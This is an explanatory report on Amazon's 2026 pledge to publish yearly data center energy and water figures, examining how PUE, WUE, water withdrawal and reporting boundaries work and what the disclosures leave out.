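# Amazon's pledge to publish the annual energy and water use of its data centers

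## What Amazon promised in October 2026 and how its figures are measured

On 2 October 2026 Amazon promised to publish the energy and water use of its data centers every year. A data center is a building or campus of buildings full of servers, the computers that hold websites, business records and, increasingly, artificial intelligence models. Amazon runs a very large number of data centers through Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing division, which rents computing power to companies and governments. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, signed the post containing the promise, *The race our nation can’t afford to lose* (2026).

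The promise is part of what Amazon calls its Data Center Commitment. *Amazon's data centre commitment* (2026), from Inside the Suits, a website that tracks corporate promises, lists the rest. Amazon says that its payments for power cover the energy and grid upgrades its data centers need, that backup generators at new sites will meet the federal Tier 4 emissions standard, and that it no longer uses nondisclosure agreements with government agencies. It also offers more than $1 billion over five years to the communities where it builds.

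Most of that list is in the present tense, so, as Inside the Suits points out, it partly describes what Amazon says it already does. Annual reporting is a commitment to future action, and anyone can check whether Amazon has published a report.

Press accounts agree that Amazon promised to report its energy and water use, but they differ on what else it promised to report. Capelouto (2026), in *Amazon launches new data center commitments*, writes that Amazon vowed to publish its energy and water use annually. Inside the Suits adds the share of carbon-free power. A longer secondhand summary lists five items: energy use, energy efficiency, water use, water efficiency and the percentage of carbon-free energy. All three are paraphrases, so a reader who wants to hold Amazon to its exact words needs the sentence in Garman's own post.

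The promise drew little notice on the day Amazon made it. The Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *Amazon to invest $1B into communities amid backlash against data center rollouts* (2026) and the Reuters story that BNN Bloomberg ran as *Amazon to invest US$1 billion in U.S. data centre communities* (2026) both led with the $1 billion investment and left the promise out.

Ten days before the pledge, Kara Hurst, Amazon's sustainability chief, said the company would seek to be more transparent about the environmental impact of its data centers, as Angelo (2026) reported in *‘Hold us accountable’ on data centers, Amazon sustainability chief says*. Hurst had made the same point in June, in Axios' *Amazon touts water savings amid data center pushback* (2026), while acknowledging that Amazon was planning for more growth overall.

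### How a data center uses electricity and water

A server turns almost all the electricity it draws into heat, and a hall of several thousand servers would overheat within minutes without cooling. Engineers call the electricity that reaches the computing equipment the IT load. The building draws more than this because fans, pumps and chillers also need power, and the transformers and batteries that condition the supply lose a little of it. Cooling is usually the largest part of this overhead, and it also uses most of the water.

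Where the weather allows, the simplest method is free-air cooling. Fans pull outside air through filters and past the servers, and the warmed air goes back out. This uses some electricity for the fans and no water. Amazon says it cools this way 90% of the time, according to ESG Today's *Amazon Achieves 75% of Goal to be Water Positive in Data Centers*.

In a sustainability report, Amazon (2020) described its preferred cooling method, direct evaporative cooling. In cooler months, outside air goes straight to the servers. In hot weather, when the outside air is too warm to cool the servers by itself, it first passes through wet material, where some of the water evaporates and cools the air, much as sweat cools skin.

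Evaporating one liter of water absorbs roughly 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a server hall cooled entirely by evaporation all year would need about 1.5 liters for every kilowatt-hour its computers used. Amazon's worldwide average for 2025 was 0.12 liters, about 8% of that, which is reasonably consistent with a fleet that cools without water nine-tenths of the time. This is only a rough check, because an evaporative system often only has to cool the incoming air slightly, and different sites use different equipment.

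The main alternative is mechanical cooling, in which a compressor pumps heat out of the building, as in a household refrigerator. A chiller that releases this heat to dry air needs almost no water, but its compressor uses a lot of electricity. Operators can therefore often reduce water use by using more electricity, or the reverse, a tradeoff AWS calls the water-energy balance. Amazon's *Water-AI Nexus report provides roadmap for water sustainability in the AI era* (2026) says that some designs use water for cooling because it makes the building more energy-efficient.

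For example, the developer Beale changed its plan for Project Blue, a large, disputed complex near Tucson, Arizona, from water cooling to air cooling. The new design needs far less water but more electricity for cooling. Beale says the complex's total power draw will be no higher than under the old plan, with less of it going to the computers.

Climate and equipment both affect how much water a data center uses. In Latitude Media's *Inside Amazon's approach to data center sustainability*, Brandon Oyer, who heads power and water for AWS in the Americas, said that Project Rainier, a 2.2-gigawatt campus in northern Indiana, will use water for only about 2 to 3% of the year, or seven to eleven days. AWS (2026) reports that switching to direct evaporative cooling in California cut water use by 85%, so a system that evaporates water can still use less than the one it replaces.

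### Withdrawal, consumption and the two efficiency ratios

"Water use" can mean either withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a facility takes in, and consumption is the part it doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. Amazon counts withdrawal, which is the less flattering measure because it can never be smaller than consumption. Withdrawal matters more to residents worried about their town's pumps and pipes, which have to deliver all of that water, while consumption matters more to those worried about a shrinking aquifer, which loses mainly the water that isn't returned.

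People often confuse water withdrawal with water consumption. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon's data centers "withdrew" about 2.5 billion gallons in 2025 and, in the same sentence, called this the company's first accounting of its water "consumption". Garman also mixes the terms in one paragraph of his post, where he compares data centers' "water consumption" with industrial "water use" and then ranks industries by "water withdrawals". Anyone who compares the first report under the pledge with another company's figure, or with a county's, should first check whether each figure measures withdrawal or consumption.

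Beside the totals stand two ratios. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a measure of overhead:

PUE = total electricity of the facility ÷ IT load

A PUE of 1.0 would mean that every kilowatt-hour reached the computers. Water usage effectiveness, or WUE, relates water to computing. Trellis' *Behind Amazon's industry-leading water efficiency score* traces it to the Green Grid, a technology trade group that developed it some 15 years ago. As AWS defines it:

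WUE = liters of water withdrawn ÷ kilowatt-hours of IT load

In a hypothetical data center, the computers use 100 million kilowatt-hours in a year, a steady draw of about 11 megawatts. Fans, chillers and electrical losses use another 14 million, so the utility's meter shows 114 million and the PUE is 114 ÷ 100, or 1.14. The site withdraws 12 million liters of water (about 3.2 million gallons) from the town's mains. It consumes 9 million liters through evaporation, and the other 3 million run off to the sewer. The WUE based on withdrawal is 12 ÷ 100, or 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour. An operator that used consumption instead would report 0.09 for the same building.

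The two ratios in this example are AWS's actual worldwide averages for 2025, and the other figures are made up. Suppose the owner replaces the evaporative system with dry chillers that need 6 million extra kilowatt-hours. The WUE improves to zero, but the PUE worsens to 1.20. A company could make either design look better by advertising only one of the two ratios.

If the owner built an identical second hall next door, the site would need 24 million liters instead of 12 million, but both ratios would stay the same. A town therefore can't learn from the ratios how much water the site will need. Oyer told Trellis that AWS had published its withdrawals because communities wanted more transparency, but added, "We still think efficiency is the metric to focus on." That is right for an engineer choosing between two designs, but a water utility needs to know the total.

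Totals and ratios are more useful together than alone because readers can use them to calculate other figures. Dividing 12 million liters by 0.12 gives the 100 million kilowatt-hours of IT load, and multiplying that by 1.14 gives the metered electricity. This only works when all the figures cover the same buildings.

Amazon describes its figure of 0.12 as seven times better than an industry average of 0.84. Axios found that Amazon derived the 0.84 from a January 2026 academic study, using a standard conversion method from the US Department of Energy, and that the industry does not report this average directly. The comparison needs care because, even if the conversion is sound, it sets an estimate of other companies' water use against Amazon's own accounts.

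### What Amazon already published and what is new

Amazon had already done, at least once, much of what it promised in October. Its *2025 AWS Summary*, a digest of its yearly sustainability report, gives both ratios for 2025 and says that Amazon matched all the electricity it used with renewable energy. Amazon had also published a PUE and the same 100% figure for 2024. It first disclosed the water total in June 2026, and Latitude Media's *Amazon finally reports its annual water use at data centers* noted that the total came without a table of earlier years.

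Amazon's October promise covers its data centers, but the energy figure that made headlines was larger. *Amazon reveals it used more energy than New Zealand in 2025* (Hale, 2026) compared the country's energy use with that of Amazon as a whole, which also runs warehouses and a delivery network.

| Item | Public before October 2026 | What the pledge adds |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use | A headline figure for Amazon in 2025 | A yearly figure for data centers |
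| Energy efficiency | PUE of 1.14 for 2025 and 1.15 for 2024 | A promise to continue |
| Water use | 2.5 billion gallons withdrawn in 2025 | A yearly figure in place of a single disclosure |
| Water efficiency | WUE of 0.12 for 2025 | A promise to continue |
| Carbon-free energy | 100% renewable matching for 2024 and 2025 | A yearly percentage, by a method not yet stated |

So the new substance is mostly in the two totals. Amazon risks little by promising to keep publishing WUE, a ratio that has improved every time. AWS puts the improvement at 20% in one year and 52% since 2021. Promising to publish totals through years of heavy construction is a more significant commitment, because those figures could become uncomfortable. If withdrawals rise by half in 2028, Amazon will have to publish the number or visibly break its promise.

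### What the promise leaves open

None of the accounts of the promise specifies what area the figures will cover. Amazon most likely means one worldwide figure each for energy and water, because it published its water total that way. However, the Data Center Commitment is aimed at American communities, and Amazon could meet the promise with national figures. The choice would affect the results because water efficiency varies by region. One version of AWS's fact sheet for Georgia gives a North American WUE of 0.08 for 2025, against 0.12 worldwide, so AWS's data centers elsewhere must average more than 0.12.

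A resident would want figures for a county or a single site, which worldwide and national totals don't provide. Amazon does have more local data, since its California fact sheet includes its total water withdrawal in the state for 2025. The state sheets don't all report the same kind of figure, though. In another version of the Georgia sheet, AWS (2026) lists a PUE of 1.08 and a WUE of 0.04, which are design values that engineers expect the buildings to achieve. The design WUE is half the measured North American average. It may prove accurate, since new buildings tend to perform better than old ones, but it is not a metered result.

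A published figure also depends on its reporting boundary, the list of facilities and activities it includes. Large cloud companies lease some of their data centers, or space in them, from other operators. In its Virginia fact sheet, AWS (2026) gives PUE and WUE for data centers "operated by AWS", which seems to exclude buildings where a landlord runs the cooling. Amazon's June 2026 water disclosure used two boundaries. According to Quartz, the total covered Amazon's worldwide data center footprint, while the 2% reduction announced with it applied only to facilities the company directly owns and operates.

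This is not improper, and Amazon may simply lack good meter readings from its landlords. But a company that moved its growth into leased space could report falling water use at its own sites while its total use rose. The first report under the pledge should therefore address leased buildings, because its figures will be hard to interpret otherwise.

"Energy use" also needs a definition. It could mean only electricity from the grid, or it could include fuel that Amazon burns on site. Leaving out backup generators, which usually run on diesel, would barely change a worldwide total because they run for few hours a year. The definition would matter more for a site that made its own power from natural gas. A gas plant commonly burns about two units of energy in fuel for each unit of electricity it delivers, so the same data center could report one figure if Amazon counted the electricity and about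 double that if it counted the fuel.

The water figures probably have a larger omission. Many power plants evaporate water to cool themselves, and the water used to generate a data center's electricity is its indirect water use. Neither Amazon's WUE nor its definition of withdrawal includes this water. If the plants supplying the invented data center above evaporated one liter per kilowatt-hour, a round number for illustration, generating its 114 million kilowatt-hours would evaporate 114 million liters, more than nine times what the site itself withdraws. With wind and solar power, the figure would be close to zero.

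Amazon's figures leave out the water used to generate its electricity. Most operators leave it out too, according to an article reposted on longform.social. The article quotes a commentator, Kimball, who credits Amazon with not simply shifting the burden elsewhere. Free-air cooling and warmer server halls save both water and electricity, which supports that view, as does Amazon's low PUE. But power plants still use water wherever they are, and a site that replaces evaporative cooling with chillers will increase the amount they use.

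Annual totals also don't show peak daily use. Garman writes that Amazon's average data center uses less than 13,000 gallons of water a day, about as much as 42 US households. That figure is averaged over the year, but data centers don't use cooling water evenly through the year. If an average building used all its water on the hottest 10% of days, it would draw up to 130,000 gallons on each of them, about as much as 420 households. A building that needed water for only 2% of the year would draw it at fifty times its annual average rate while the cooling system ran. These calculations are based on a fleet average, and individual sites may not follow either pattern. But a water utility has to size its pumps and mains for demand on hot afternoons, when other customers are watering their lawns, and it can't work out that demand from an annual figure.

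The same is true of electricity. Dividing a year's kilowatt-hours by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average draw, but the grid has to be able to supply the peak draw.

None of the accounts mentions assurance, which is a check of the figures by an outside auditor. Auditors offer two main levels. For limited assurance, they make inquiries, do a little testing and report that they found nothing to suggest the figures are wrong. Reasonable assurance takes much more testing and ends in a positive opinion, closer to what shareholders get for a company's financial statements. An unaudited total from Amazon would still be informative, because a company that large has a lot to lose by inventing one. The more realistic risk is that the total is correct but few readers notice what it leaves out. An auditor's statement would help with that too, since it normally has to specify what the auditor checked.

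They also don't mention a penalty. Garman made the promise in a company post, not in a permit condition or a contract with a county, so if Amazon stops publishing the figures, the consequence is embarrassment. Inside the Suits says that four kinds of public paper could settle whether Amazon keeps its commitments, "none of them Amazon's". This is true for power prices, generators and secrecy agreements, since utilities, regulators and counties produce those records, but Amazon itself will measure the annual figures, decide what they cover and publish them.

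### When a first report could appear

The accounts of the promise give no publication date. Amazon issues a sustainability report each year, and press coverage of the latest, for 2025, dates from 2 July 2026. The water total for 2025 came out three weeks earlier, on 11 June. The figures follow the calendar year. If Amazon keeps to this schedule, the first figures under the pledge will cover 2026 and appear in June or July 2027.

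Inside the Suits has set a deadline of 2 October 2027, one year after the post. Amazon never agreed to that date, but it is a sensible outer limit. If Amazon had published nothing by then, it would be at least three months behind its usual schedule.

People who live near a new data center will also have to wait for figures that cover its first full year. If it starts up in January 2027, Amazon would publish the figures for that year in the summer of 2028, about eighteen months later.

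## Testing the water figure against Amazon's earlier reporting

From 2022 until June 2026, Amazon published a water ratio for its data centers every year but no total. In 2022 AWS set a goal of becoming water positive by 2030, which means returning more water to communities than its data centers use. In an early version of Amazon's *Water Positive Methodology*, the company promised that along the way it would publish its worldwide WUE, which it had just released for the first time, and a map of its water projects.

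Amazon reports that the ratio fell every year, from 0.25 liters per kilowatt-hour in 2021 to 0.19, 0.18, 0.15 and, in 2025, 0.12. But if its computers used more than about twice as much electricity in 2025 as in 2021, its data centers still withdrew more water in 2025. Readers could not check whether this had happened because Amazon did not publish totals. Google, Microsoft and Meta had been publishing theirs since at least 2020, according to Latitude Media.

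### The leaked memo and the first total

In an internal memo written shortly before AWS announced its goal in 2022, staff discussed what to make public. The investigative newsroom SourceMaterial and the Guardian obtained the memo and reported on it in October 2025. By their account, executives chose to count only the water that data centers use directly, leaving out the water used to generate their electricity, partly out of concern for Amazon's reputation. The memo forecast direct use of 7.7 billion gallons a year by 2030. Amazon replied that the memo was obsolete and misrepresented its current strategy.

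Amazon published its first total on 11 June 2026, writing that all its data centers together had withdrawn about 2.5 billion gallons of water in 2025. That is about 5% of what metropolitan Seattle consumes in a year, according to *Amazon Says Its Data Centers Use 2.5 Billion Gallons of Water* (Day and Ma, 2026).

Amazon's July sustainability report gives the total as 9.4 billion liters, Axios' *Amazon's AI expansion drives emissions to record high* (2026) gives 2.48 billion gallons, and the European edition of Amazon's June announcement gives 9.5 billion liters. These are all roundings of the same number. Converting the rounded 2.5 billion gallons back to liters gives 9.46 billion, which looks more precise than it is. The July figure of 9.4 billion liters is the better baseline.

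If the memo's forecast counted water the way Amazon does now, withdrawals in 2025 were about a third of the forecast for 2030. Reaching 7.7 billion gallons by then would take growth of about 25% a year. Amazon may have done better than its staff expected, since it has halved its water use per unit of electricity since 2021. Or most of the growth may be still to come, because the largest AI campuses are only now starting up. Telling which explanation is right would take several years of totals.

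### Which buildings and which water the figure covers

Amazon's 2025 water figures don't all cover the same buildings. The differences are easy to miss because the figures usually appear side by side.

| Figure for 2025 | Data centers it covers |
|---|---|
| 9.4 billion liters withdrawn | Leased, owned and shared |
| WUE of 0.12 | Owned and leased, according to Day and Ma |
| 22% of withdrawals in areas of high or extremely high water stress | Leased and owned |
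| 2% fall in withdrawals from 2024 | Owned and directly operated by Amazon |

"Shared" seems to mean colocation, where Amazon rents space in a building that another company runs. Day and Ma report that colocation supplied about a fifth of Amazon's computing power in 2024 and that the efficiency ratio excludes it. Quartz wrote that Amazon's accounting omits these sites entirely. That conflicts with the word "shared" in the July report, and Day and Ma's narrower claim is probably right. If so, dividing the total by the ratio to estimate Amazon's electricity use would combine figures that cover different sets of buildings.

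The 2% fall covers fewer sites than any of the other figures, although Latitude Media reported it as a fall in Amazon's total withdrawal. The sites it leaves out are a large part of the fleet. *Amazon Data Centers Consumed 2.5 Billion Gallons of Water in 2025* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that AWS owned about 28.4 million square feet of data center and office space in 2025 and leased a similar amount, and that Amazon gave no separate water figure for leased sites. Withdrawals across the whole fleet could therefore have risen in 2025, but nobody outside the company can tell without a total for 2024.

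Amazon's *AWS Customer Water Withdrawals Methodology* (2026), written for cloud customers who want to know their own share, gives the company's fullest account of what it counts. Amazon includes cooling water, the water that staff use in kitchens and toilets, and the water that fills fire tanks. It takes most of the numbers from utility bills and from the reports of the companies that run shared sites, and estimates the rest. It excludes offices, warehouses and factories, as well as AWS equipment in customers' own buildings.

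Reclaimed water, the treated wastewater that a data center buys for cooling, counts as a withdrawal. In 2025, Amazon used it in place of 849 million liters of drinking water, about 9% of total withdrawals. Subtracting that amount to count only fresh water leaves about 8.6 billion liters.

Neither the endnotes of the July report nor the customer methodology mentions construction water, which builders use to mix concrete, keep down dust and flush new pipes. Amazon defines its boundary by what supports the delivery of cloud services and refers to "operational" data centers, so its figures most likely exclude construction water. For a town with a large campus under construction, the first years of water use would then never appear in those figures.

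The total includes both evaporated and discharged water. Kerry Person, who oversees data center operations at AWS, told Day and Ma that the company counted both because it wanted to be conservative. So outlets that wrote "consumed", as Oladimeji did in that headline, overstated what Amazon had reported. It is hard to know by how much, because Amazon doesn't publish how much water it discharges.

A footnote in Amazon's *Water stewardship* allows a rough estimate of consumption. To convert an industry average from consumption to withdrawal, Amazon assumes that data centers evaporate two of every three liters they take in. If that were true of its own sites, they would have consumed about 1.65 billion gallons in 2025. Amazon's equipment may well differ from the average, so this estimate is good only to an order of magnitude. TechInformed's *AWS gives cloud customers annual water withdrawal estimates*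 notes that GRI 303, a widely used reporting standard, requires companies that follow it to disclose withdrawal, discharge and consumption separately. Amazon would end the confusion by reporting its water use this way.

Amazon wrote in June that a third party had assured its water withdrawal and replenishment data, and it adds in the customer methodology that an independent auditor verifies the figures for every site each year. That is better than the pledge, which doesn't mention an audit. However, the assurance statements linked from the July report cover carbon emissions, renewable energy and environmental certificates, but not water. Without the auditor's statement, readers can't see the level of assurance or exactly what the auditor checked.

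### Whether to count the water used by power plants

Amazon leaves out indirect water use, which is the water evaporated by the power plants that supply its data centers. For most data centers, this is probably larger than direct use. Amazon's data centers withdraw 0.12 liters for each kilowatt-hour their computers use. With a PUE of 1.14, that is about 0.105 liters for each kilowatt-hour on the utility's meter. Indirect use is larger if the power plants supplying that electricity evaporate more than 0.105 liters per kilowatt-hour. A gas plant with cooling towers typically evaporates several times that much, and a nuclear plant evaporates even more.

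The water used by power plants is worth counting both because the amount is large and because cooling designs shift water use between the data center and the power plant. Near Phoenix and in Saudi Arabia, Amazon uses chillers that need no outside water, so these sites add no cooling water to its total. But Amazon says that chillers typically need 25% to 35% more electricity. If power plants in the same dry region supply that extra electricity, some of the water that the data center saves evaporates at the plants instead.

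In the invented example from the previous section, this effect could cancel the entire water saving. The data center evaporated 9 million liters a year, which its owner could avoid by installing dry chillers that use an extra 6 million kilowatt-hours a year. If the local power plants evaporate 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, generating that electricity would itself evaporate 9 million liters, and the switch would save no water. If the plants evaporate much less per kilowatt-hour, the switch would save most of the 9 million liters. An operator can't tell which case applies without looking at indirect use.

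Amazon might even benefit from reporting its indirect water use, meaning the water used to generate the electricity it buys. It defends evaporative cooling by arguing that chillers strain the grid on hot days, and a figure for indirect water would often strengthen that argument.

The best argument against counting power-plant water is that it comes from somewhere else. A data center may draw on one river while the plants that power it draw on five others, and the combined total doesn't show how much water was taken from any one of them. A town deciding whether its wells can support a new campus needs only the figure for the water the campus itself would use. Power plants in many places also already report their own water use, so if data centers reported it too, anyone adding up the two industries' totals would count the same water twice.

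Estimating the water used to generate a data center's electricity is also difficult in practice, because electricity from many plants mixes on the grid and nobody can trace a kilowatt-hour to its source. An estimate based on the average local grid would differ from one based on the wind and solar power that Amazon buys. The second could be close to zero, even for a data center whose local grid runs mainly on gas.

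These are good reasons to keep indirect water out of the main total, but not to omit it altogether. Amazon faces the same difficulties with carbon but publishes that figure anyway. Its July report lists 3.74 million metric tons of emissions from purchased electricity separately from the 15.37 million tons from its own operations. Amazon could report indirect water the same way and state its method. Meta already reports indirect water consumption and is the only company to do so, according to a Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam study that Latitude Media cites.

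### The average of 13,000 gallons a day

Matt Garman claims that the average Amazon data center uses less than 13,000 gallons of water a day. The annual total of 2.5 billion gallons is about 6.85 million gallons a day, or enough for 527 data centers using 13,000 gallons each. The more exact total of 2.48 billion gallons gives 523. For Garman to be right, the total must therefore cover more than about 525 data centers.

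According to press reports, Amazon has about 924 facilities, which would make the average about 7,400 gallons a day. That is consistent with the claim of "less than 13,000," but an executive who wanted to show how little water data centers use would hardly have chosen 13,000 if 7,400 had been available.

The most likely explanation is that the two counts include different things. Amazon's customer methodology refers to edge sites, which are facilities near users that deliver content quickly, and to shared sites run by other companies. A press count of facilities may include hundreds of these, while Garman may have counted only full data centers. He may also have left out the water used at the other sites, or averaged over the United States alone. Amazon could resolve this by publishing the number of facilities next to the total.

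Whatever the right count is, the average is a poor guide to water use at any one place. Small edge sites and sites that use no water for cooling lower the average, so a large campus in a hot region probably uses much more. A campus also usually has several buildings, and each may count as a data center in Garman's average.

### Why returning 9.4 billion liters is only 75% of the goal

Amazon puts its progress toward being water positive at 75%, up from 53% in 2024 and 41% in 2023. It also reports that its data centers withdrew 9.4 billion liters of water in 2025 and, by coincidence, gives the same figure for the water its projects returned to communities, which looks like a return of 100%.

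The current edition of the rules, Amazon's *Water Positive Methodology* (2026), gives this formula:

water positive % = (reused water + water from replenishment) ÷ (total withdrawal − water from sustainable sources) × 100

Reused water is water a data center sends directly to someone else, such as a farmer who irrigates with it. Replenishment is the water Amazon's projects return. Sustainable sources are recycled water and rainwater collected on site.

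By itself, the formula widens the gap rather than explaining it. Subtracting the 849 million liters of reclaimed water from 9.4 billion leaves a denominator of about 8.55 billion, and dividing 9.4 billion by that gives 110%. Any reused water would raise the result further.

So Amazon must be counting less than 9.4 billion liters of returned water toward this goal. 75% of 8.55 billion is about 6.4 billion liters, and the remaining 3 billion must belong elsewhere. In the July report, Amazon lists the 9.4 billion under the heading "Replenishment across Amazon", which suggests that the figure includes water returned for other goals. Amazon has a separate water goal for India that covers warehouses and offices as well as data centers, and it reports having reached 120% there. Projects for that goal probably account for much of the difference.

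Timing may also matter. In one place Amazon writes that its projects returned 9.4 billion liters in 2025, and in another it attributes the amount to projects active "at the end of 2025". If the figure is the annual capacity of those projects, some of them will have delivered less during the year. Amazon doesn't break the figure down, but anyone trying to do so could start with its *Water Replenishment Project Portfolio* (2025), which covers the 35 projects announced by August 2025.

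Two different accounts of how much water Amazon returned support the estimate of 6.4 billion liters. Latitude Media reported that Amazon had returned two-thirds of the water it withdrew, while Amazon wrote that it returned 3 gallons for every 4 it used. Both are right if Amazon returned 6.4 billion liters, which is 68% of all the water it withdrew and 75% of the total excluding reclaimed water.

The percentage can rise even if Amazon uses much more water. If Amazon doubled its withdrawals to 18.8 billion liters, with 6 billion of that coming from reclaimed water, and its projects returned 13 billion, it would score 102% and meet the goal. These amounts are plausible. Amazon expects its existing contracts for reclaimed water to save 6 billion liters of fresh water a year, and at the end of 2025 it had projects under contract to return more than 18 billion liters, though not all of that would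 count toward the data center goal.

Returned water is also harder to measure than withdrawn water. Amazon meters the flow where it can, such as through a pipe. For many wetland and forest projects, it uses a model based on soil, slope and rainfall, which it later updates with actual rainfall. When it pays to connect homes to a water supply, it assumes how much each home uses. For some projects that improve water quality without adding water, it counts the volume that became cleaner. Outside experts check the volumes, and a project must be one that wouldn't have happened without Amazon's money, but the volumes are still less certain than those on a utility bill.

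The water also doesn't always return to the place it came from. Amazon prefers projects in the river basin where it withdraws water but allows a wider area when nothing closer is available. Amazon (2026) says it now returns more water in Aragón, Spain, than its data centers there use. Such a surplus raises the worldwide percentage but doesn't help a dry county in another country.

Amazon's goal partly addresses this problem because it requires the company to be water positive both worldwide and in every water-scarce basin where AWS withdraws more than 25 million gallons a year, about as much as 230 American households use. But the 75% figure measures only worldwide progress. A list of the basins above the threshold, with a percentage for each, would be more useful to the people who live in them.

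### Two sets of efficiency gains

AWS reports in its yearly summary that WUE improved by 20% in 2025 and by 52% since 2021, but in its fact sheet for Georgia it gives these gains as 33% and 60%. Amazon may have revised its past figures between the two documents.

More simply, the Georgia gains of 33% and 60% seem to be for North America. The worldwide ratio fell less, by 20% in 2025 (from 0.15 to 0.12) and by 52% since 2021 (from 0.25). The North American ratio is 0.08, so a 33% fall would mean it was 0.12 in 2024, and a 60% fall would mean it was 0.20 in 2021. Both are plausible round numbers for a region that does better than the world average.

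Amazon does not appear to have restated the worldwide series. Day and Ma gave the 2024 ratio as 0.15 before the July report came out, and Amazon still gives that figure. The written definition has changed slightly, though. The early version of Amazon's methodology defined WUE as liters per kilowatt-hour of energy used in data centers, while the current one divides by IT load alone. With a PUE of about 1.14, dividing by IT load makes the result about 14% higher. This is more likely loose wording than a real change, but Amazon could confirm that all five years use the same definition.

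### Figures for individual states

The most geographically detailed water totals Amazon publishes are for whole states. AWS fact sheets give total water withdrawals in 2025 for at least Virginia, Oregon (AWS, 2026), and California, where the total was 154,160,322 liters. For Georgia, AWS gives ratios.

| State | Million liters withdrawn in 2025 | Million gallons | Share of worldwide total |
|---|---|---|---|
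| Virginia | 996.2 | 263.2 | 10.6% |
| Oregon | 914.4 | 241.5 | 9.7% |
| California | 154.2 | 40.7 | 1.6% |

Together the three states account for about 22% of the worldwide total. Northern Virginia is Amazon's largest region by IT load, yet Amazon's data centers in Oregon withdrew almost as much water as those in all of Virginia. The Oregon data centers must use considerably more water per unit of computing, perhaps because summers in eastern Oregon are hot enough to keep the evaporative coolers running longer.

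The Virginia figure also allows a test of the 2% worldwide fall. Amazon reports that it cut water use in Northern Virginia by 42% in 2025. If nearly all of its Virginia water goes to that region, it withdrew about 1,718 million liters there in 2024 and saved about 720 million in 2025. But a 2% fall at the sites it owns and operates is at most about 190 million liters, even if those sites used the entire 9.4 billion. So if all of the Virginia saving was at sites Amazon owns and operates, its other such sites withdrew at least 530 million liters more than the year before.

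This would also explain Amazon's claim in the July report that it reduced cooling water use worldwide by 938 million liters in 2025, which is far too much for a 2% fall. The figure makes sense if it adds up the savings from particular measures without subtracting the extra water used by new data centers. Northern Virginia alone would then account for about three-quarters of those savings. The worldwide decrease may not apply in places where Amazon is expanding.

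AWS customers can see figures for smaller areas, but the figures cover only their own usage. Since 2026, an online dashboard has shown each customer an estimate of the water withdrawn on its behalf in each AWS Region, a cluster of data centers such as those in Ohio or around Frankfurt. The estimates go back to January 2022, according to WaterWorld's *AWS adds water withdrawal reporting to sustainability dashboard*, though Amazon's methodology gives 2023 as the start.

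Amazon calculates these shares from the top down. In its example, a cluster withdraws 500 cubic meters of water. One group of servers draws 60% of the cluster's power, so Amazon assigns it 300 cubic meters. Amazon then assigns 75 cubic meters to a cloud service that takes up a quarter of those servers, and 37.5 to a customer responsible for half of that service's use. The customer sees only the last number, and an outsider would need every customer's figures to calculate the Region's total.

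To make this calculation, Amazon needs the total for each cluster, and it collects the underlying data site by site. It therefore already has an audited figure for each data center and chooses not to publish it. Day and Ma note that Google and Meta publish theirs. On 29 September, Amir (2026) complained in the headline of *Amazon is spending $20 million to support water conservation* that Amazon "still won't say how much water it uses". That was out of date for the worldwide total, but it is fair if it refers to the Colorado River, where the money is going, because a state total doesn't show how much water comes from one river.

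### What to check in the next report

The first thing to check is whether the total for 2026 covers "leased, owned, and shared" data centers, which would make it comparable with the 9.4 billion liters for 2025. If Amazon's description of the total omits the word "shared", a lower figure may only mean that the company has left out the buildings other companies run.

The auditor's check for 2025 left out the water that staff use at shared sites, but the check will include it from 2026. Amazon puts the amount at less than 3% of its footprint, or at most about 280 million liters. If the published total covers the same water as the auditor's check, it could rise by up to that amount without any increase in water use.

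Next, a reader should check whether the new report still gives the 2025 total as 9.4 billion liters. In its methodology for customers, Amazon promises to recalculate past years' figures when its method changes significantly. It has done this with other measures, such as carbon intensity, which it revised in July for every year back to 2019. Revising old figures is good practice as long as the company publishes both the old and new values and explains the difference. If the method has changed, comparing a new total with an unrevised old one does not give a valid growth rate.

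The total and the ratio are also best read together. If WUE improves from 0.12 to 0.10, Amazon can announce a 17% gain, but withdrawals will still rise if its computers use over 20% more electricity than in 2025. The same comparison would be useful for Virginia, Oregon and California. Saving copies of the current fact sheets would help, since AWS may replace them.

Finally, the leaked forecast can be used to roughly check growth. If withdrawals rose by the same percentage each year from 2.48 billion gallons in 2025 to 7.7 billion in 2030, they would reach about 3.1 billion gallons, or 11.8 billion liters, in 2026.

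## Testing the electricity figure against Amazon's earlier reporting

Amazon has published a water total for its data centers for one year, but no electricity total for any year. SourceMaterial's *Amazon’s hidden data centres* reported that the company had never said publicly how much energy its data centers use. The July 2026 sustainability report still does not give that figure, and Trellis' *AI threatens Big Tech’s clean energy agenda* pointed out that it has no electricity total for Amazon as a whole either. The first energy figure under the pledge will therefore have no official baseline.

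The headline that Amazon used more energy than New Zealand seems to contradict this, but Hale's article compares the greenhouse gas emissions of Amazon (80.9 million metric tons in 2025) and New Zealand (77.8 million in 2024), which doesn't show which used more energy. Amazon probably does use more electricity than New Zealand generates, which is roughly 44 terawatt-hours (44 billion kilowatt-hours) a year.

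### Figures that look like an electricity total

Several other numbers in Amazon's July report are easy to mistake for electricity use or its growth.

| Figure for 2025 | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 34% increase | Emissions from purchased electricity, after credit for renewable purchases |
| 131,000 gigawatt-hours (131 TWh) | Yearly output of carbon-free energy projects that Amazon supports |
| 42 gigawatts | Capacity of those projects once all of them are running |
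| 131 million kilowatt-hours | Electricity saved in warehouses and similar buildings |

Axios shortened the first of these to "a 34% increase in electricity", which reads as if Amazon used a third more power. The magazine New Energy World reported that Amazon's electricity demand rose 35%. That number doesn't appear in the energy pages of Amazon's report and may come from the same emissions figure.

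Amazon's reported emissions from electricity can grow much faster than its electricity use because its headline carbon figures use the market-based method, which gives a company credit for the renewable power it buys. Only emissions from the rest of its electricity count, so a modest change in use or purchases can change the total substantially. Amazon's total under this method was 2.76 million tons in 2023, 2.80 million in 2024 and 3.74 million in 2025. The location-based method ignores purchases and applies the average emissions of each local grid, so it is a better guide to how much electricity a company uses.

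The 131 TWh is probably the expected annual output of the whole portfolio, not what the projects generated in 2025. Running all 42 gigawatts at full power for a year would produce about 365 TWh, and 131 TWh is 36% of that, which is already high for a portfolio made up mostly of solar and wind farms. Amazon says some of the projects are still unbuilt. If many were, the working ones would have had to run at an implausibly high rate to generate 131 TWh.

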